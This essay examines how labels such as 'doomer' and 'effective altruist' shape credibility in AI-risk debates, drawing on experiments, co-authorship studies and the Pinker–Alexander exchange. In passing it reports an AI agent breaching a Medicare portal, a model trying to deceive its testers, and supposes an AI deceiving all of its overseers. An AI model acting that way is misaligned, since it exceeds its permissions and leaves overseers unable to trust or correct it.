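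In the first, 150 people rated the likelihood of 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen claims were speculative, and five described real events, such as the US government's secret mind-control experiments. Some participants read that the claims were "conspiracy theories" and the others that they were "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 under either label. The real events averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance and was the opposite of what Wood had predicted.

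People may already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. The 802 participants read a news article in which Canada's governing party denied spending public money on its election campaign. The headline mentioned either "Corruption Allegations" or "Conspiracy Theories". Participants then rated how believable the accusations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 4.89 with the first headline and 4.81 with the second. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 0.07. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The data are compatible with a true penalty of up to 0.23 points, but a phrase that silenced debate ought to have a larger effect.

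A dismissive tone may have an effect that the bare label does not. Other researchers gave 1,000 Americans different statements about the assassination of President Kennedy. Belief that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone averaged 6.25 out of 10 among people whose statement didn't mention conspiracy theories, and 4.78 among those whose statement called that idea an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory". But the second group had to disagree with their statement to express belief in a conspiracy. People tend to agree with survey statements, so some of the difference probably had nothing to do with the label.

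People resent the phrase "conspiracy theory" even though it seems to have little effect on belief. Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, suggest that people use the label because they already disbelieve a claim, rather than the reverse, as is usually assumed. They first repeated Wood's comparison with 170 people and again found no effect on belief. In the "ideas" group, 42 participants supplied the label themselves, later misremembering that they had read about "conspiracy theories". Excluding them did not reveal an effect either.

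The researchers then varied how plausible the claims were and asked people how they would label the claims and their believers. In one pair of statements, one alleged that drug companies conduct risky research that can harm the public, and the other that they deliberately spread diseases. In an experiment with 151 people, who each saw only one version of each pair, the difference in plausibility accounted for 16% of the variation in how readily they called a statement a conspiracy theory and 24% of the variation in how readily they called its believers conspiracy theorists. In an earlier experiment with 150 people, who saw both versions, it accounted for 11% of the variation in both cases.

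"Doomer" may work in the same way. Someone who calls Eliezer Yudkowsky a doomer has usually already rejected his argument and is using the word to tell others so. If a survey found that people who say "doomer" also disbelieve warnings about AI, that would therefore not be evidence that the word had persuaded anyone.

Wood also suggests that the label might still damage a theorist's reputation, even if it leaves the theory's intact, because films often present conspiracies as exciting and the people who believe in them as paranoid. Neither set of experiments measured what participants thought of a named person given the label.

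### Labels for people

Scientists have long feared that the public will stop seeing them as scientists if they recommend policies. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts. The posts ranged from a report of new evidence to a call for a specific policy. A member of the team describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Readers found Wilson equally credible whether he described the evidence, called for action on climate change, or called for lower emissions from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and the drop was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

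This is encouraging for a researcher who wants to recommend an AI policy, but it is weaker evidence about labels, because nobody in the experiment called Wilson an activist and participants thought all the posts were more scientific than political. Conservatives trusted Wilson less than other people did, whichever post they read.

People seem to judge a scientist as slightly less competent when the scientist adopts the name "activist". Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, asked 491 Americans to read statements by two environmental scientists. One said "I also consider myself a climate activist" and described going to rallies. The other shared findings with the media and in public lectures. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the other scientist's at 5.65 (*d* = 0.15).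 If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the non-activist would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the activist about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Participants also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with the two statements about equally.

The effects were larger in a second experiment with 636 people. This time police had arrested the activist for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or natural gas, while the other scientist taught and organised lectures. Participants rated the activist's expertise at 5.42 and the other scientist's at 6.24 (*d* = 0.63). On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence was 6.71 in the activist's findings and 8.15 in the other scientist's (*d* = 0.54). They also trusted the activist's whole field a little less.

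Both experiments paired the label with behaviour that might justify it, so they can't isolate the effect of the word. People are often called "doomers" when they have done nothing more disruptive than publish a forecast. Each participant also judged both scientists, which probably made the contrast more noticeable than it would be to someone reading a single article.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest and found a scientist who took part no less credible than one who only endorsed it. This doesn't necessarily contradict these results because, as Thürmer and colleagues point out, the study didn't include a scientist who stayed out of the matter. Siding with the protesters may itself reduce a scientist's credibility, whether or not the scientist joins the protest.

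Party politics has a much larger effect. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose political leanings came from real tweets. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. They rated moderately Republican scientists 9% less credible and moderately Democratic ones 7% less. Much of the loss came from respondents on the opposing side. Democrats, for instance, trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. The results held in a second sample of 2,000 people.

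Together, these experiments suggest that a label hurts a speaker's credibility more by placing the speaker among the listener's opponents than by being rude. An official who says that effective altruists belong to the "woke left" may therefore damage their credibility with Republicans more than one who calls them doomers. Similarly, a researcher might lose credibility with Democrats who come to see him or her as part of the Trump administration's accelerationist wing.

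### Keeping a distance

Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) proposed that people resist social changes they admit are needed partly because they don't want to associate with the people who advocate them. In five related studies, summarised in Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, negative stereotypes of environmentalists and feminists made people less willing to associate with them and to do what they recommended.

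In a study that Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* quotes, people were less motivated to adopt environmentally friendly habits when the advice came from a "typical" environmentalist than when it came from an "atypical" one or from someone the researchers had not categorized. The uncategorized person did no worse than the atypical environmentalist, so the problem seems to have been the stereotype rather than the advice.

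This is consistent with the finding that people agreed equally with activist and non-activist scientists. People can agree in private, but visibly changing their habits can make them look like the activist they dislike. In Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment, participants reported somewhat weaker intentions to act after reading about the scientist with an arrest record (6.31 compared with 6.99 out of 10).

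Most of these experiments are poorly suited to detecting this effect, because nobody else sees an anonymous participant's answers. Douglas and colleagues describe one that came closer, in which Lantian and others (2018) asked French internet users to write texts supporting or criticising conspiracy theories about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting. Those who wrote in support feared social exclusion more, although they were only following instructions.

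Some people who work on AI seem to distance themselves in a similar way, such as the alignment researcher who disowned "that crazy safety stuff" and Daniela Amodei, who doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism". But someone who had never accepted the label would say the same thing, so such remarks are weak evidence that anyone was afraid of it.

### How far the results apply to AI

The closest tests of the AI labels present the names without a speaker. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies attitudes to effective altruism, divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group saw only terms such as "effective altruism" and "existential risk reduction", another saw only descriptions of the same ideas, and the third saw both. Most terms did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably not knowing what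 the terms meant. "Longtermism" was unpopular in all three groups, including the one that saw only the description, so a better name would probably not make it popular.

Few Americans knew the name "effective altruism" before the 2026 campaign against it. In another survey, of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, Rethink Priorities estimated that 12% would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Judging by how people explained effective altruism, only 1% to 2% really knew what it meant. Of those, 65% to 70% had a positive opinion of it and 20% to 28% a negative one. Those who had also heard of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX rated effective altruism lower.

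A label can't evoke a stereotype that the listener has never learned. In 2025, calling someone an effective altruist would have had little effect on most of the public without an explanation, so whoever explained the term had most of the influence. When Rethink Priorities gave a friendly description of the movement to people who hadn't heard of it, only 7% reacted negatively. "Doomer" needs less explanation, which makes it more comparable to "activist".

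ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which people viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. Someone who distrusts AI scientists for that reason might think better of one who admits the danger, so an insult like "doomer" could even make that scientist more credible.

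Researchers could test the effect of these labels directly and cheaply by showing people the same warning from the same computer scientist, introduced as an "AI researcher", an "AI doomer" or an "effective altruist", and the same reassurance from someone introduced as an "AI researcher" or an "accelerationist". On the present evidence, a single neutral use of "doomer" would probably have a small effect on strangers, and a use that signalled that the speaker belonged to the opposing party would have a larger one. Hearing a label hundreds of times over several months might have more effect, but none of these experiments lasted longer than one sitting.

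### When a label is fair evidence

Trusting someone less because of a label is sometimes reasonable. If a listener can't check a warning, they have to consider how likely the speaker would be to give it whether or not the danger were real. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. The listener converts their initial probability into odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

P(speaker warns, if the danger is real) ÷ P(speaker warns, if it is not)

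Suppose one speaker would warn of a danger with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.8 if it were not. This speaker is 1.125 times as likely to warn when the danger is real (0.9 ÷ 0.8). A second speaker would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real but only 0.3 if it were not, which gives a ratio of 3. If a listener starts out thinking the danger is 10% likely, or odds of 1 to 9, the first speaker's warning raises that probability to about 11% and the second speaker's raises it to 25%. Both speakers are equally good at noticing real dangers, so the difference is due only to how often they raise false alarms.

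A label is therefore fair evidence if it gives the listener information about the speaker's false alarms. "Doomer" seldom does, because it means the person warns about AI, which the listener has just heard them do. It would be more useful to know that the speaker had warned about five earlier technologies that turned out to be harmless.

A warning from a notorious alarmist is no reason to feel safer. The first speaker warns far too often, but their ratio is still above 1, so their warning makes danger slightly more likely. They are more informative when they do not warn. The ratio is then 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5, which lowers the listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 5%.

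The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate. People who are sure that AI is safe will count every warning about it as a false alarm and then cite the total as a reason to ignore the next one, which is circular. The rate has to come from cases where the truth is already known, and there are few of those for advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that track records don't yet favour either side.

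Once a listener has checked the steps of an argument, the speaker's label and character have no bearing on whether to believe it. For example, Timothy Gowers's calculation of how many lives a small cut in extinction risk would save gives the same result whether he is a doomer or an investor.

Many arguments mix steps that anyone can check with claims that only insiders can check. A researcher who says that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers is giving testimony, so it is fair to ask about their motives. A biased speaker can also present only the true arguments that favor one side. Readers can correct for this by looking for the missing arguments, since the speaker's bias doesn't make the ones presented less true.

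### Money on both sides

Labels such as "EA-funded" and "industry-backed" give some information about false alarms because they point to a philanthropic or commercial interest. The same calculation applies to both. Suppose a safety researcher is paid by a donor who is convinced that AI could cause extinction. If the researcher would have trouble keeping the job after deciding that the danger was small, their warning has a lower likelihood ratio. An investor whose shares would lose value under strict regulation has a similar reason to find AI safe. If the investor would give reassurance with probability 0.9 when AI is safe and 0.8 when it is dangerous, the reassurance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 in favour of safety.

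A statement is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest. The same investor would issue a warning with probability 0.2 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, a ratio of 2. A safety researcher who announced that the danger was overstated would deserve similar attention. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue a warning, which is good evidence that Coxon believed it. It is weaker evidence that the warning is correct, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

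Money can distort what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Donors who fear AI tend to fund researchers who already fear it, and AI companies tend to hire people who want to build it. All of these people may be honest, but the public still hears more warnings, or more reassurance, than it would if funders chose researchers at random. In that case, the sensible response is to give less weight to how many people agree, without accusing any of them of lying.

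Shared funding also matters when the people funded rely on the same sources. If two speakers with likelihood ratios of 3 reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 9, and a listener who began at 10% should move to 50%. If the second speaker is only repeating the first, the listener should move only to 25%. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of donors and the reports about paid pro-industry influencers can help listeners look for shared sources. But a common donor doesn't prove a common source, since two laboratories with the same funder can run separate experiments.

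It can be hard to tell whether a speaker has an interest in raising alarm or in playing it down. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies profit from warnings. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by demanding more research, and many other industries copied them. AI executives, on this account, instead talk about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control the technology. Kayser-Bril notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not mention societal collapse as a risk of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the one-sentence statement on extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules.

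The sequence shows that the warnings reached politicians, but it is poor evidence of why executives gave them. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. A cynical executive would have kept developing AI, but a sincere one might have done the same if they expected rivals to continue regardless. The failure to pause is therefore little evidence of whether the executives were sincere.

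If Kayser-Bril is right about the motive, executives would warn of extinction whether or not they believed in it, and the public should largely ignore their warnings. But that would not show that AI is safe. The essay's publisher, AlgorithmWatch, works on harms that automated decisions already cause, so it has a stake in drawing attention back to them. That stake does not refute the essay, just as Anthropic's share sale does not refute its employees' fears.

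### Who gets quoted and hired

Even a speaker whom the public would trust still needs an editor or an official to give them a hearing. Alabrese and colleagues also showed their profiles of scientists to 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers attribute the imbalance to the large number of liberals in the sample, because conservative journalists were about as biased against Democrats as liberal journalists were against Republicans.

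A gatekeeper's bias does more harm than a reader's. A reader who distrusts a scientist has at least seen the scientist's opinion, but an editor who leaves out the article decides for all the newsletter's readers.

Labels may also help some people get quoted. A reporter writing about "doomers and boosters" needs an example of each, and Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen are easily recognised ones. Reporters using that format are most likely to leave out people who fit neither label, such as a researcher who thinks the risk of extinction is 2% and wants better testing.

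The best-known dispute over access in Washington concerns staff. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had funding from Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This deserved scrutiny, since a fellow can influence which experts a senator meets and which questions come up at a hearing, but the source of a fellow's salary is not evidence of what the fellow advised.

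Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, responds to the suspicion that officials are listening to a narrow clique. People who worry about AI come from many countries and professions, and some build AI for a living and would lose money under strict rules. Frazier thinks this variety should make officials hesitate before dismissing them as a fringe. Their agreement supports the argument to the extent that they formed their opinions separately. But Frazier also says that many of them joined the community through effective altruism. Frazier counts some people who merely "raised similar doubts" as well, which makes the community look more varied than its core may be.

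Industry has at least as much access, as David Sacks showed when he helped weaken the plan to review new models. Anyone who thinks a donor's money disqualifies a congressional fellow should apply the same rule to an adviser with investments.

### Keeping quiet

Silence is the hardest of the three effects to measure, because it leaves no record. The best figures come from outside AI. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists from various countries, many of whom said they hesitated to share political views on social media. The scientists also expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiments had found, so some may have kept quiet to avoid a penalty that was mostly imaginary. Still, between 2016 and 2022, 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter posted at least one opinion on a contested issue such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of other American users.

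Scientists also worry about what their colleagues think of them. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt one's ability to do objective work. Colleagues review papers and sit on hiring committees, so their opinion could matter more to a young researcher than the public's.

The accounts from the AI field describe individual cases, mostly involving employers. Geoffrey Hinton said that leaving Google let him talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google followed a dispute with managers over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Both cases show pressure on critics of AI, Hinton on the safety side and Gebru on the ethics side, but a company can exert that pressure without labelling anyone. Bristow and colleagues withheld references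 from their paper on the "false binary", which is a clearer sign of caution about the factions themselves.

Silence can mislead the public even when everyone who speaks is honest. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers think AI poses a serious risk, and half of those 40 say nothing for fear of being called doomers. If the other 60 all speak freely, the public hears from 80 people, only 25% of whom are worried. The reverse can happen at an AI safety organisation, where someone who has come to think the risk is small may keep quiet so that colleagues don't take them for an accelerationist.

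Worried researchers with moderate views are also probably more likely to stay silent than those who expect catastrophe, because they have less reason to put up with an insult. The worried researchers the public hears from will therefore tend to be the most alarmed. This makes the doomer stereotype look more accurate than it is and gives other moderates another reason to keep quiet.

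## Which arguments are answered and which are dismissed

Even when researchers speak up and the public trusts them, their opponents may never answer their arguments. It is often easier to explain why someone would believe a claim than to show that the claim is false. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to hold such a silly opinion. Factional labels make this quicker because each one suggests an explanation. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament, "effective altruist" an odd philosophy, and "accelerationist" a stake in AI companies.

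### Explaining the speaker

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". This claim about where the idea came from may be a good reason to look for a mistake in the idea, but it does not identify one.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a post by a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, lists three motives that commentators attribute to AI executives who warn of extinction. The executives may be advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of doing office work. They may want to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news. Or they may hope that governments will allow only a few well-connected companies to build AI, which economists call regulatory capture.

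Alexander thinks all three explanations are false, partly because experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Many executives also gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that they did not invent the fear to sell products. But the danger could still be imaginary even if Alexander is right about the motives. Both the accusation and the defence are about the executives, so a reader learns little from either about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

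Criticism of motives is fair when it accompanies a reply on the merits. One way to check for such a reply is to delete every sentence about the speaker and see what is left. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) passes this test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejected Jacob Coxon's suggestion that humans might be gone within five years. But he first defended Coxon against people who had called the former Anthropic researcher an entry-level employee and, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Marcus then separated what Coxon could testify to, such as what people inside the laboratories believe, from predictions outside Coxon's expertise.

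People with an obvious interest can also answer an argument on its merits. In a November 2025 essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize aims to automate human work, replied to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They complained that there was no standard argument to reply to, so they chose the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the closest thing to one. They object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Anyone can check this against the book, and the objection's merit doesn't depend on Mechanize's interests.

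The one respectable defence of dismissing arguments is that nobody has time to answer them all. A legislator who receives 20 long arguments and can read two needs some way to choose, and a label might help. But someone who skips an argument has no basis for an opinion of it, and people who filter by label can easily come to believe they have refuted the arguments they skipped.

### Who writes with whom

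Individual examples can't show how common dismissal is. Two studies have instead measured the contact between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that began separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and just under 10% both.

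They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and linked any two who had written one together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors in the same field. Their separate figures for each field imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same researchers had paired up at random, about 49 would have crossed.

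The method produces part of this separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the terms in their papers, and people who write a paper together share its terms. An author whose papers match only safety terms therefore cannot be linked to one whose papers match only ethics terms. All 17 crossing links must involve authors who matched both kinds of terms. These authors make up 51% of the network, and the calculation apparently assigned them to one side or the other.

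Suppose coin tosses decide the topic of every paper, and two co-authors have written three papers each, including one together. If each author is classed by the majority of their papers, the two will be on the same side 62.5% of the time, even though neither prefers one field to the other. The study's significance tests don't correct for this, because they shuffle the labels without regard to what each author wrote. The observed figure of 83.1% is a good deal higher than 62.5%, so the divide is probably real, but it is smaller than a comparison with pure chance suggests.

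Roytburg and Miller also found that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the top 5% were on 88%. They conclude that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 53% and 86%. A few prolific people connect researchers in this network whatever the topic, and the contact between safety and ethics relies on them only slightly more than other contact does.

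Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is better evidence of distance. Removing the 400 best-connected authors also raised the share of links between researchers on the same side to 90.7%.

Co-authorship measures cooperation, but people can answer each other's arguments for years without cooperating. Opponents seldom write papers together, which is why the adversarial collaboration on AI risk was unusual. Someone has to read the papers to find out whether the two fields reply to each other's arguments.

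### Who answers whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, did this with the help of language models. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

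A model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" was how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, and "integration" was how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined the scores to define four ways of handling the divide.

| Way of handling the divide | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
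| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

A coexistence paper presents the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing the tensions between them. A bridging paper discusses the disagreements and looks for problems the two fields can work on together. A confrontational paper tries to discredit the other field.

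Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. The model would have counted a paper on how to stop a robot from falling over as disengaged, even though such a paper has no reason to discuss biased hiring. The 95.4% therefore shows how rarely either field discusses the other, and an unknown share of it is dismissal.

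In the few papers that engage with the other field, ethics researchers are more confrontational. They rejected the other field's framing outright in 26 papers (1.48%), compared with 6 papers (0.34%) by safety researchers. Some ethics researchers replied on the merits, arguing that fears of losing control assume that AI works better than deployed systems often do. Others made the distraction argument, that a focus on future threats hides harms already taking place. Safety researchers mentioned ethics in 40% of their papers, though usually in passing, while ethics researchers mentioned safety in 25% of theirs.

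The collection leaves out social media and, like the earlier review of safety papers, LessWrong and similar forums, so this difference doesn't mean that safety researchers are politer. Some of the 32 confrontational papers may contain excellent arguments, since the category depends on a paper's stance, not its reasoning.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

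The two fields have more problems in common than their lack of contact would suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both of them study:

- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain;
- systems whose designers have misunderstood or wrongly specified what they should do;
- unreliable tests and benchmarks;
- weak governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- failures when real conditions differ from the training data;
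- malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often approach the same problem from different directions. For instance, ethics researchers ask whether someone refused a loan by a computer can get a useful explanation, while safety researchers try to trace what happens inside a model so that they can monitor it. Each field's solutions can also affect the other's problem. For example, methods that stop a language model from producing toxic speech can make it treat marginalised groups worse.

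The fields engage with each other most directly on human values. About 30% of the bridging papers and 31% of the confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging papers might use a safety method to give a model certain values and discuss whose values those should be. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attacks, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did.

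This section is based on reading the papers rather than counting citations, which would have been simpler, because a citation doesn't show that anyone has answered an argument. A count would treat the pause letter's footnote to *Stochastic Parrots* as contact between the fields, even though the paper's authors objected to the letter. It would also miss replies that name nobody, and would give the same weight to a careful rebuttal and a sneer. Citation counts are mainly useful for finding where replies are missing, because a field that never cites another has probably not answered it in print.

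### The argument that extinction is a distraction

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a good test case because people use it both as an argument and as a way to avoid one. It can be set out like this:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
3. Without that talk, more would go to the harms AI is already doing.
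4. Those harms deserve it more, because they are certain and they fall mostly on people with little power.
5. So people should talk about extinction less.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender's reply to the pause letter is the best-known version of the argument that concern about AI risk distracts from present harms. In Roytburg and Miller's summary of such views, this distraction leads to "deferred justice", in which people who suffer discrimination now have to wait until the world has dealt with a speculative danger. Nicolas Kayser-Bril uses a comparison with the tobacco industry to explain why companies might want the distraction.

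Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, applies the argument to the companies' own staff. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, Korman argued that the real danger from AI is mundane security failures like this one. In Korman's view, the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes the danger worse by distracting the people who build the product.

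None of this contradicts the claim that AI could cause extinction. Someone who says "AI might kill everyone" and hears "that distracts from biased software" has received a reply about priorities, which works only if the danger is small. If there were a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, hardly anyone would call it a distraction. The fourth premise therefore depends on how large the danger is, but people often make the argument instead of addressing that question.

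The second and third premises are about cause and effect, so researchers can test them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested them in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

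People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. If talk of extinction distracted readers from other worries, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

This is strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, the claim that hearing about extinction makes members of the public care less about present harms. But money and time are more limited than concern. A person can worry more about every risk at once, while an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. The experiments also used only a few headlines, which may not have the same effect as months of coverage. They leave open whether legislators, donors and editors have neglected present harms, and whether Korman is right about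 the laboratories.

The argument that alarm about extinction draws money and staff away from present harms depends on whether the total is fixed. Suppose a regulator has 10 people working on present harms. If the alarm leads it to move four of them to catastrophic risks, it has 40% fewer people working on present harms. If the alarm instead leads the legislature to fund 16 people, and five of them work on catastrophic risks, the other 11 can work on present harms, one more than before.

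The evidence is mixed. Britain's safety summit, which grew out of concern about advanced AI, also discussed bias, but the AI Security Institute later dropped the subject. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, slightly more papers match only ethics terms (2,959) than only safety terms (2,874), so safety work has not displaced ethics work at the conferences. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if fewer people had worried about extinction.

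### Two other objections

Swoboda and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that skeptics mostly made their case in the popular press and that philosophers had rarely examined it rigorously. They reconstructed three common arguments: the distraction argument and two about the danger itself.

The argument from human frailty is that the danger comes from people who misuse AI or handle it carelessly, rather than from AI itself. This usefully corrects stories about malevolent machines and favours different remedies, such as controlling who can use a model. But it doesn't make catastrophe less likely. A plague that a terrorist designs with the help of AI would kill as many people as one that an AI designs for its own purposes. The argument counts against the fear of losing control only if AI systems never do serious damage that nobody asked for. The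 Medicare breach might be relevant, depending on whether anyone told the agent to get in.

The "checkpoints for intervention" argument is that a catastrophe would take many steps, and people could notice and stop it at any of them. This is more of a direct answer, and its strength depends on whether the checkpoints can fail for the same reason. If there are five, each with an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that the AI can deceive all of its overseers, the chance that every checkpoint fails is at least 10%, however many there are. A skeptic who relies on this argument therefore needs a reason to think the checkpoints are independent, and the worried side has to show that deception on that scale is a realistic possibility.

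### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public exchange of autumn 2026 was between Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for books on language and human progress, and Scott Alexander. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. On 20 September Alexander accused Pinker of calling him and others like him "paranoid and preposterous" and challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake.

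Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The table lists each man's main claims and the other's response.

| Who | Claim | What it is about | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Intelligence is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, so nobody can extrapolate it to omniscience | AI | Answered with evidence about successive models |
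| Pinker | Most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous | AI | Alexander took it partly as an insult, then replied to the arguments behind it |
| Pinker | Debates before an audience are a poor way to find the truth | How to argue | Alexander agreed |
| Alexander | AI will surpass human intelligence, and nobody has a good reason to expect it to stop short | AI | Pinker returned to the nature of intelligence in November |
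| Alexander | The chance that AI wipes out humanity is between one in five and one in three | AI | Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points" |
| Alexander | Pinker has attributed fear of AI to being male, paranoid or unconventional, or has boosted people who do | Pinker's conduct | Pinker denied making personal attacks |
| Alexander | Pinker's public writing on AI has been dishonourable | Pinker's character | Pinker had already apologised for any unintended offence |

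Pinker and Alexander did answer each other on intelligence. Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to AI, and added that any system can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. Alexander replied that the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't require it to be omniscient. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will overtake people.

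Alexander also pointed out that different mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, other primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

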